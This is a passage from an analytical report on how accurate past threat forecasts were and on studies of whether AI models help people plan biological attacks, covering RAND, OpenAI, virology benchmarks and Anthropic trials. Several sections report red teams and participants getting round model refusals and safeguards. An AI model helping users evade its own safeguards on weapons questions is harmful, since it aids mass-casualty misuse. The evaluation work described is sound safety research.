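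The pressures Lin describes therefore don't push every threat estimate upwards. Their effect depends on whether the assessor is asking for money to meet a danger or defending something the danger would make useless. His examples are also a selection of disappointments, and he doesn't count how often optimism proved correct, so they cannot show how large the bias is.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 had the opposite incentive, because they were asking for limits on their own research. Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. Researchers usually inserted it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain might escape and spread a toxin gene, antibiotic resistance or even cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone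 the most worrying experiments. The following February about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety measures graded by estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these measures into rules for the research it funded.

Fears about recombinant DNA soon faded. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to accidentally become capable of causing an epidemic. Government scientists then exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s and had exempted most ordinary experiments by the early 1980s. In 2008 Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* that, as far as anyone knew, none of the countless experiments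 since Asilomar had endangered public health.

The assessment changed mainly because evidence showed that the laboratory strain was much worse at surviving and spreading than feared. The burden of proof also shifted from researchers, who in 1975 had to show that an experiment was safe enough, to critics, who a few years later had to give a reason to think it dangerous.

Whether this was a false alarm depends on what the scientists had claimed. Berg and colleagues wrote that some of the new molecules could prove hazardous and that nobody knew enough to tell. Later evidence resolved that uncertainty without contradicting them, but it did contradict people who went further and treated an epidemic from ordinary laboratory work as likely. The evidence is of little use for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, which the organisers at Asilomar left off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet biological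 weapons programme was starting to use the same genetic methods.

### When a warning may have prevented the harm

After the rules on recombinant DNA were relaxed, laboratories did vastly more experiments under much lighter controls, and no accidents followed. This suggests that the earlier absence of accidents was not due to the rules holding back a common danger. The evidence covers only the work that the NIH exempted, however. The agency kept tighter controls on the most dangerous experiments, and we can't infer from the safety of the exempted work what would have happened without those controls.

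Nuclear terrorism is harder to judge because nobody tested what would happen with weaker protections. Lugar had helped create a programme that secured and dismantled weapons in the former Soviet Union. By his count, it had contributed to the destruction of 6,624 nuclear warheads by 2005. It had also helped remove every nuclear weapon from Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The danger was real, as police in Prague showed in 1994 when they seized nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The programme may well have prevented a disaster in the 1990s.

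The programme's protection is a weaker defence of the forecasts that experts gave Lugar in 2005. They knew about the programme and should already have included its continuation in their estimates. If a 20% estimate was well judged, only more protection than they expected could explain why the event didn't happen, and an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen anyway.

Prevention does not explain every failed warning. Hafnium bombs were never built because the effect they depended on did not exist. In 2002, US intelligence agencies wrongly claimed that Iraq already had weapons stockpiles, and the later invasion cannot explain that error. In the same estimate, they judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked. That forecast cannot be tested because the invasion removed the condition it depended on.

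The most useful evidence for judging warnings like this is about attempted attacks. If safeguards prevented attacks, investigators should find people who tried and failed at the step that the safeguards protected, such as buyers who could not get material or plotters whom the police caught. If the warning was wrong, they should find few attempts, or attempts that failed for unrelated reasons. Al-Qaeda's anthrax project in Afghanistan is mixed evidence. *World at Risk* was right that the intention was real, but the American invasion of 2001 broke up the project seven years before the commission called for urgent action. Where some countries adopted a safeguard and similar ones did not, investigators can also compare them. Otherwise, they may have to wait for trials, defectors or captured files to learn whether anyone was trying.

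## Scored sets of forecasts

Rutherford's moonshine speech and the other famous failures cannot show how often sceptics are wrong, because people forget the sceptics who were right. In the 1990s some American defence writers expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide. O'Hanlon (2018), in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*, recalls the objection that electromagnetic radiation penetrates at most 100 to 200 metres of water and that sonar was already mature. Submarines can still hide, and hardly anyone retells the story because the predicted change did not happen.

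To get an error rate, researchers have to take a whole list of predictions that somebody wrote down in advance and score every one.

### Technology forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or better and were counted as accurate. Business computers and cheap worldwide communication were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

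Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one 50%. Muehlhauser adds that some forecasts were too vague to judge well, and that nobody knows how obvious the forecasts seemed to other experts in 1967.

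All 100 forecasts were claims that something would happen, so the evaluation did not test any denials. Someone who denied every forecast would have been right roughly 55 times, ten more than Kahn and Wiener.

Forecasters in the 1990s scored better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a think tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as available if anyone in any country had successfully tested a complete system, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally.

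The average accuracy was 0.76. Predictions about gathering and using information, which included cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while predictions about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti point out that Albright had found a similar split in forecasts from 1967, with about 80% correct in computing and communications and less than about half correct in every other field.

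The 0.76 depends heavily on the scoring rule. Fye and colleagues, whom Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. They required the technology to arrive close to the predicted year (within six years either way for a 20-year forecast), while Kott and Perconti accepted anything that had arrived by 2020, however early. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made", so their scores cannot show whether the forecasters were appropriately confident.

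About five of the 81 statements were denials that a technology would arrive, all from a book that O'Hanlon published in 2000. He expected no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, no battery-driven battlefield vehicles, no lighter tanks, and no networks able to distribute images on the battlefield. Kott and Perconti give no separate scores for these. He was wrong about images, because American ground troops were watching live drone video within a few years. Under the scoring rule, a single experimental system anywhere is enough to refute a denial. By 2018 the US Army had shot down small drones in trials with a laser on an armoured vehicle, so the denial of laser weapons arguably failed too, even though lasers had barely changed ground combat.

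Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which matter most for dual-use threats. They also did not count technologies that nobody had predicted, an omission they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study.

O'Hanlon's own review of his book tests scepticism more directly. In 2000 he had sorted 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant an improvement of at most a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that forces could do things they could not even attempt before. In 2018 he graded the results:

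| Forecast in 2000 | Was moderate | Was high | Was revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19 technologies) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8 technologies) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2 technologies) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Overall, he got 19 of the 29 forecasts right. His forecasts of moderate change were right 17 times out of 19, but none of his eight forecasts of high change was right. Seven of those eight technologies, including biological weapons, advanced less than he had expected, and the eighth, robotics, advanced more. Forecasting moderate change for every technology would have been right 24 times, but would have missed the revolutions in computer hardware, computer software and robotics.

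O'Hanlon scored his own forecasts, on a scale he describes as subjective. He says he did not adequately foresee how vulnerable better computers would make armed forces to cyberattack, which he thinks may be the most consequential development of the period. Cyber vulnerability was not one of his 29 categories, so missing it did not affect his scores. In a companion paper, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (2018), he correctly argues that working through a broad list discourages hype based on a few hand-picked technologies. However, a list fixed in advance can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

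In 1981 researchers described 18 possible developments in mental health care, of which nine were predicted to occur by 2011 and nine were predicted not to. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 forecasts were right. They don't say how the five errors were divided, so between four and nine of the negative forecasts could have been correct.

### Intelligence forecasts

Canadian intelligence analysts did much better than Kahn and Wiener, though on questions with much shorter horizons. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. Internal versions of the reports gave numerical probabilities for events such as elections and wars, mostly within about a year. Two experts from outside the analysts' division determined what had happened and agreed on 90% of a test set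 of 50 forecasts.

Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts by analysts. The analysts put the probability on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the events' overall frequency as the probability would have scored 0.240.

The analysts were underconfident, which bears on how to read a reassurance from them. Mandel and Barnes looked for a correction that would have matched the stated probabilities to the outcomes, and the best one replaced each probability f with

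f²·² / (f²·² + (1 − f)²·²)

This formula turns 10% into about 0.8% and 25% into about 8%. So when these analysts called something very unlikely, it was probably even less likely than they said. The formula describes only one group of analysts, though, and Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting it.

Their study included claims that something would not happen but did not score them separately. One analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Another was 90% sure that distrust would prevent a country and an armed group or other partner from forming a stronger alliance. Both are denials, so a reader can't find all the denials by looking only for low probabilities. The data are public, and someone could sort the claims by wording.

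Of the 1,943 forecasts with numerical probabilities, about a fifth had no clear outcome, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main analysis. This improved the result only slightly, since the Brier score rose only to 0.090 when they included these forecasts with partial scores. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. It again found good calibration with some underconfidence, and no support for the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

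The Canadian analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried that the two results were not comparable. The Canadian results are even harder to transfer to dual-use technology. An analyst who follows a government for years sees many elections and border disputes, and soon learns how each ended. Someone judging whether a new technology could enable a biological attack gets almost no such feedback.

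Intelligence agencies could collect this evidence, but Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most of them do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions. The organisers' summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

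| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results all depended on how fast language models improved, so a forecaster who misjudged that trend would have been wrong on every row of the table. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

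The same people underestimated AI but were too optimistic about carbon capture, so they weren't sceptical about new technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which predicted that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

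The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, so the scores give no reason to favour either the worried or the unworried participants on catastrophic risk. The tournament also provides limited evidence on biological risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* notes that the tournament had only 14 experts on the subject, eight of them graduate students.

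*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar bias in other AI forecasting contests, which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. But Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were better calibrated, so the pace of progress was at least partly foreseeable.

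The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to the question of AI-enabled biological misuse. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would reach various capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. The median respondent thought this would happen after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team as of April 2025.

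The forecast was therefore at least five years too late, although the respondents had made it only months before. They may have been right about the models available when they answered, since the institute writes that AI achieved some of the capabilities in the months after the survey. But the comparison gives only the latest possible date for the virology milestone, because an earlier model might also have passed if tested.

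In the respondents' defence, they were predicting the result of a comparison that nobody had yet made. Anyone who expected a team of virologists to score much higher than it did would have put the milestone too late, even if they had predicted AI progress perfectly. The mistake still matters because an official relying on such forecasts would have planned for several more years before the milestone.

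The experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. AI has now done so, but the experts would not necessarily put the risk at 1.5% today. An expert who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have imagined it arriving alongside much more capable AI in general. That expert could reasonably respond to o3 passing in 2025 by deciding that the test was easier than it had seemed, instead of raising their estimate of the risk fivefold. The early date contradicts the experts' forecast of what AI could do, but it does not show that their estimate of the risk without the milestone was too low.

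### How often confident denials fail

None of these studies gives an error rate for confident claims that a dual-use technology will not enable serious harm. O'Hanlon's 19 forecasts of moderate change come closest, and two of them were wrong. Even if he graded them fairly and they were independent, 19 forecasts are so few that the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 33%.

The scores give some reason to trust sceptics. Most technologies improve slowly, so someone who predicts little change is usually right. The Canadian analysts' results show that professionals can also assign low probabilities reliably when the questions are short-term and familiar.

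But officials usually ask for a threat assessment because a technology has started to improve quickly, and sceptics did worst in fast-moving fields. Predictions in 1967 that computing would not advance tended to be wrong, and forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI in the 2020s. A claim that AI models will not acquire some knowledge or reach some test score for years therefore deserves little confidence without specific evidence.

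Claims about what people can physically do with AI's help are different. Predictions about physical technology failed more often than predictions about information. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that forecasters of a 2025 laboratory trial expected AI to help novices far more than it did. This is some reason to give more weight to people who doubt that good answers from AI will soon lead to working weapons. The evidence comes from a few studies of quite different questions, so we can't use it to calculate how much more.

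To quantify reliability, researchers would need to choose claims without regard to how they turned out. They could take every assessment that a fixed list of intelligence agencies, scientific panels and AI companies issued over a fixed period, and extract each claim that a technology would not enable a particular harm. They should also include the warnings from those documents. Otherwise an assessor who dismissed every danger would look no worse than one who could tell real dangers from imaginary ones.

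People who don't know the outcomes should record each claim with its date, probability and any caveats. Independent judges should then score each claim by whether someone has demonstrated the capability, not whether an attack has happened. They should score claims of "impossible", "not yet", "no more than existing tools allow" and "unlikely" separately, and compare the results with simple forecasts that assume either that nothing changes or that trends continue. They should also publish the share of claims too vague to score, since assessors can avoid being wrong by being vague.

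Even if the judges found no false reassurances, they would need a sample of 59 independent claims to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 5%, and 299 to be equally confident that it was below 1%. AI companies release new models so often that 59 claims would not take long to collect. But a company often uses the same tests and safeguards for several successive models, so a single hidden mistake, like the gap in Anthropic's filters, could affect many of its assessments. Dozens of claims from a few companies may therefore amount to only a handful of independent ones.

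## Written tests and benchmarks of AI help with biological weapons

Most assessments of whether AI makes biological attacks easier rest on written tests. Researchers ask people to plan an attack or answer hard biology questions, give some of them access to an AI model, and compare the results. Nobody handles anything dangerous, and the work takes hours or weeks. The first tests with a control group came out in early 2024, and their results were reassuring. Two years later, models were outscoring specialists, and AI developers no longer felt able to give the same reassurance.

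### RAND's teams of mock attackers

In the 2024 RAND study, Mouton and colleagues gave each of four attack scenarios to three teams of three people. One team had only the internet, one also had model A, and one also had model B. Each plan received one score for biology and one for operations, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. Three extra teams with different backgrounds worked on one of the scenarios.

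| Teams | Overall score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Four teams with the internet only | 3.52 on average |
| Four teams with model A | 3.64 on average |
| Four teams with model B | 2.96 on average |
| Extra team new to biology and to language models, with model A | 2.12 |
| Extra team new to biology and to language models, with model B | 1.25 |
| Extra team skilled at getting past a model's safeguards, with model B | 5.24 |

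The eight main teams with a model scored an average of 0.22 points lower than the four without one. The gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. The models may still have helped, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A study of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true effect was at least about 1.4 points, enough to lift the average plan from 3.5 to 4.9.

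The extra teams show why Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's members mattered more than its model. With the same model and scenario, the team skilled with language models scored four points higher than the team of beginners. The chat logs suggest that the skilled team's biology score came mostly from careful reading of scientific papers, rather than from its skill at evading safeguards. Its plan was also graded without the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

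Refusals also affected the result, because Model A declined many detailed questions and its users went back to Google. The study was therefore a fair test of what a public chatbot offered in 2023 to people who struggled to get round its safeguards, but a poor measure of the information the model could have provided without them. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that counted as satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues thought this might be because planning an attack is very hard, because their volunteers were poor stand-ins for real attackers, or because the exercise itself hindered planning. Either of the last two problems could have produced a null result even if the models were dangerous.

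### OpenAI's study and its footnote

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a weapon to releasing it. A specialist from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

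Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it. For students, the difference was 0.25 points. The differences for completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, but models tend to write long answers, which can raise a completeness score even if the user has learned nothing more. The experts seem to have benefited more than the students, but OpenAI gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the groups came from expertise.

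OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 offered "at most a mild uplift". None of the gains counted as statistically significant, but this depended on how OpenAI corrected for running many tests. If researchers run ten independent tests for effects that do not exist, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference by luck at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests a result must meet a 0.5% threshold. OpenAI compared several outcomes across five tasks and two groups of people, and it applied this correction. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that.

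The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test, because OpenAI had set out to learn whether a model makes people more accurate. In his view, the correction for multiple comparisons is meant for researchers who search their data without a clear hypothesis, and OpenAI had one from the start. He added that experts improved on all five tasks, which he compared to five coin tosses all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. On one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score that OpenAI considered worrying, compared with one of the 25 without it.

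Marcus is right about the correction, at least for the main question, but his other arguments are weaker. The same experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent the way coin tosses are. If the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task. The four-to-one result could also easily be luck. If five of the 50 experts were going to reach the worrying score whatever tool they had, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. Choosing the most striking task after seeing the results is what the correction is supposed to discourage.

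A statistically significant result would not have settled whether GPT-4 was dangerous, because nobody knew how large a gain in test scores would matter to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also wrote that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects and that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false positive. These limitations are hard to reconcile with its claim that GPT-4 provides "at most" a mild uplift.

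Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, objected that RAND and OpenAI had both stated conclusions broader than their tests. RAND had tested planning but concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, and OpenAI had tested access to information but wrote about creating a threat. Walsh also criticised OpenAI's scoring, which gave participants no credit for later steps if they missed an early one. Someone who knew nearly everything could therefore score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

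OpenAI's staff found that dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, yet biological terrorism has been rare. They inferred that a lack of something else, such as laboratory access or training in virology, is more likely to hold attackers back. If so, a model that only makes information easier to find may add little to the risk.

### A review of thin evidence

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published research and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk, but that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of future risk. They found four studies in which people had tried to get dangerous help from language models. The earliest, from 2023, had no comparison group that used only the internet. In another, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 models without giving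 the number of participants or saying whether the result was significant. The other two were the RAND and OpenAI studies. Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four.

The review is more convincing about the weakness of the evidence than about the absence of risk. Peppin and colleagues wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND had found a slight decrease, the statistical significance of Anthropic's result was unknown, and the significance of OpenAI's result depended on the disputed correction. All the models in these studies were more than a year old when Peppin and colleagues presented the review in June 2025.

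Peppin and colleagues had a better argument about what the studies left out. An attacker has to obtain materials, make the agent and release it, and nobody had studied how access to a language model affects those stages. They cited an estimate that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. They wanted assessors to study the whole chain of steps, not just how well a model answers biology questions.

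### Models overtake specialists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which appeared in April 2025, asks about laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and a participant must pick all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

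Expert virologists averaged about 22% on a virology test. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the leading model of the time beat 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities. Later models did better. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives scores of 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.4% for the later Claude Mythos Preview. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61%, while human experts scored 31%.

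However, these scores exaggerate the gap between a model and a working virologist. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, whereas a virologist in a laboratory can ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. The marking was also all-or-nothing, so an expert who was right about most of the statements got no credit, although a working virologist usually has to solve only the problem at hand.

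Zhang and colleagues tested how much such models help people, using 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered the shorter questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of these two conditions. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the hardest tasks. Those with models could use several leading ones from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4.

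Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 1 to 4.6, or 18%, close to the 17% that the researchers report. Accuracy with models was therefore about three and a half times as high as without them. The odds ratio's confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with models.

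On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. With models, they also scored higher than the experts on the human pathogen test (41% to 31%), but lower on a test of molecular biology (25% to 33%). These effects are much larger than any reported in 2024, and the whole confidence interval is well above zero. Although the study had 57 participants, the evidence is narrower than that because the ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the shorter questions. Some participants also had experience in testing language models, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in using AI.

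The exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long virology problem, on which people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they think this removed much of the advantage of having a model. If they are right, a large part of the help models give novices is in finding and choosing sources. But the result is hard to interpret, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to answer.

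Models often scored higher alone than when participants used them. On the molecular biology test, for instance, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice as much as novices with models. The novices were also overconfident: when those with models said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. Overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than in a test, because someone who is certain of a wrong answer could waste weeks acting on it.

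About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that the safeguards hardly mitigate misuse. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the virology test avoids explicitly hazardous topics, so a filter for weapons questions would often have nothing to block. Also, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with stricter filters.

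### Trials with trained biologists

Trained biologists are also a concern, because they start much closer than novices to being able to make a weapon. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a virus that scientists had already described. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Claude Mythos Preview without its usual refusals. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

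Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than the internet-only group's. But no one wrote a complete protocol, and even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result.

The groups were small, so the averages are uncertain. For example, biologists who used the older Claude Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than those who later used Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been less helpful for this task, but the earlier group also had four days instead of three in which to use their 16 hours, and chance could explain the rest of the difference. In five further runs, Mythos Preview worked alone and averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists added little or nothing to what the model could already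 do.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to judge how much Mythos Preview would help someone develop a weapon capable of mass casualties. The median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and no one gave it a 4. The specialists praised how it condensed weeks of reading into one session. They also found that its guesses sounded as confident as its statements of established fact, and that it tended to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to devise a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to work.

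These results give some reassurance that Mythos Preview could not replace the judgement of a top specialist, but they do not show that it gave no help. Anthropic measured help against the tools people had in 2023, so the baseline does not rise with each new model.

### Why companies added safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google changed their precautions before most of this evidence existed. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and it added safeguards as a precaution.

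The common reason, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), was that developers could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), notes that they acted despite incomplete evidence about real-world risk. None of the companies had found that its model had helped anyone cause harm.

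Better models prompted the decisions, but the standard of proof had also changed. The 2024 RAND result could justify opposite decisions depending on the standard used. Its confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Because that interval includes zero, an assessor who wants proof that a model helps before adding safeguards would see no reason to add them. One who instead wants proof that the model does not help would have to ask whether an improvement of 0.8 points would be dangerous, and nobody knew.

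Like the emergency-room rule, the new standard is sensible for deciding when to act, but a decision based on it is weak evidence that the danger is real. A company may be unable to rule out the danger because it has found strong signs of it, or merely because its tests are poor. Three such decisions should not count as three independent findings, because the companies tested similar models and partly relied on the same kinds of benchmarks.

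Later in 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These claims go further than saying that Anthropic could not rule out serious help, so they are a stronger warning than the one in 2025, but they still rest on tests and expert opinion.

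### Can instructions replace experience?

Brent and McKelvey think that the early assessments were wrong even about the models of 2024. In their view, assessors wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and they used benchmarks that missed how AI could help both beginners and people who already had some skill.

Brent and McKelvey give three kinds of evidence. They take the case of a Norwegian extremist, who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training, as a sign that determined amateurs can carry out complex technical work. They also review past efforts to write down how to construct viruses, and argue that words can convey the necessary steps. Finally, they questioned three models from 2024 about making poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate.

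In the Norwegian case, one person succeeded at difficult chemistry. This shows that an amateur can learn a dangerous technique alone, which few careful assessors have denied, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Aum Shinrikyo's record also suggests that success with chemicals is a poor predictor of success with living material.

The conversations with the models are more relevant, but they tested the quality of the models' answers rather than what a novice could do with them. Brent and McKelvey can recognize a good answer, whereas a novice might ask the wrong question or fail to notice a bad answer, as Zhang and colleagues' overconfident participants often did. Without an internet-only group for comparison, the conversations also cannot show how much the models added to published papers. Anthropic, which has its own reasons to take the danger seriously, warns that there is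 a large gap between having even a perfect written protocol and carrying it out in the laboratory, because the work is difficult for experts too.

Brent and McKelvey's criticism of the benchmarks was better founded. RAND's main teams mixed several kinds of expertise, and its two teams of beginners had no internet-only team of beginners to compare with, so the study provided little evidence of how much a model helps either a beginner or a specialist. The virology results also give some support to Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge. If a model can explain why an experiment failed better than most virologists can, at least some of what people learned at the bench can be put into words. But written tests don't measure manual skill, or the ability to notice that something has gone wrong before anyone asks about it. To find out how much these skills matter, researchers have to watch novices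 do the work, as in the Active Site trial.

### Viruses designed with AI

Language models mainly help people use existing knowledge. Biological design tools, trained on data such as DNA and protein sequences, might help people create something new. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

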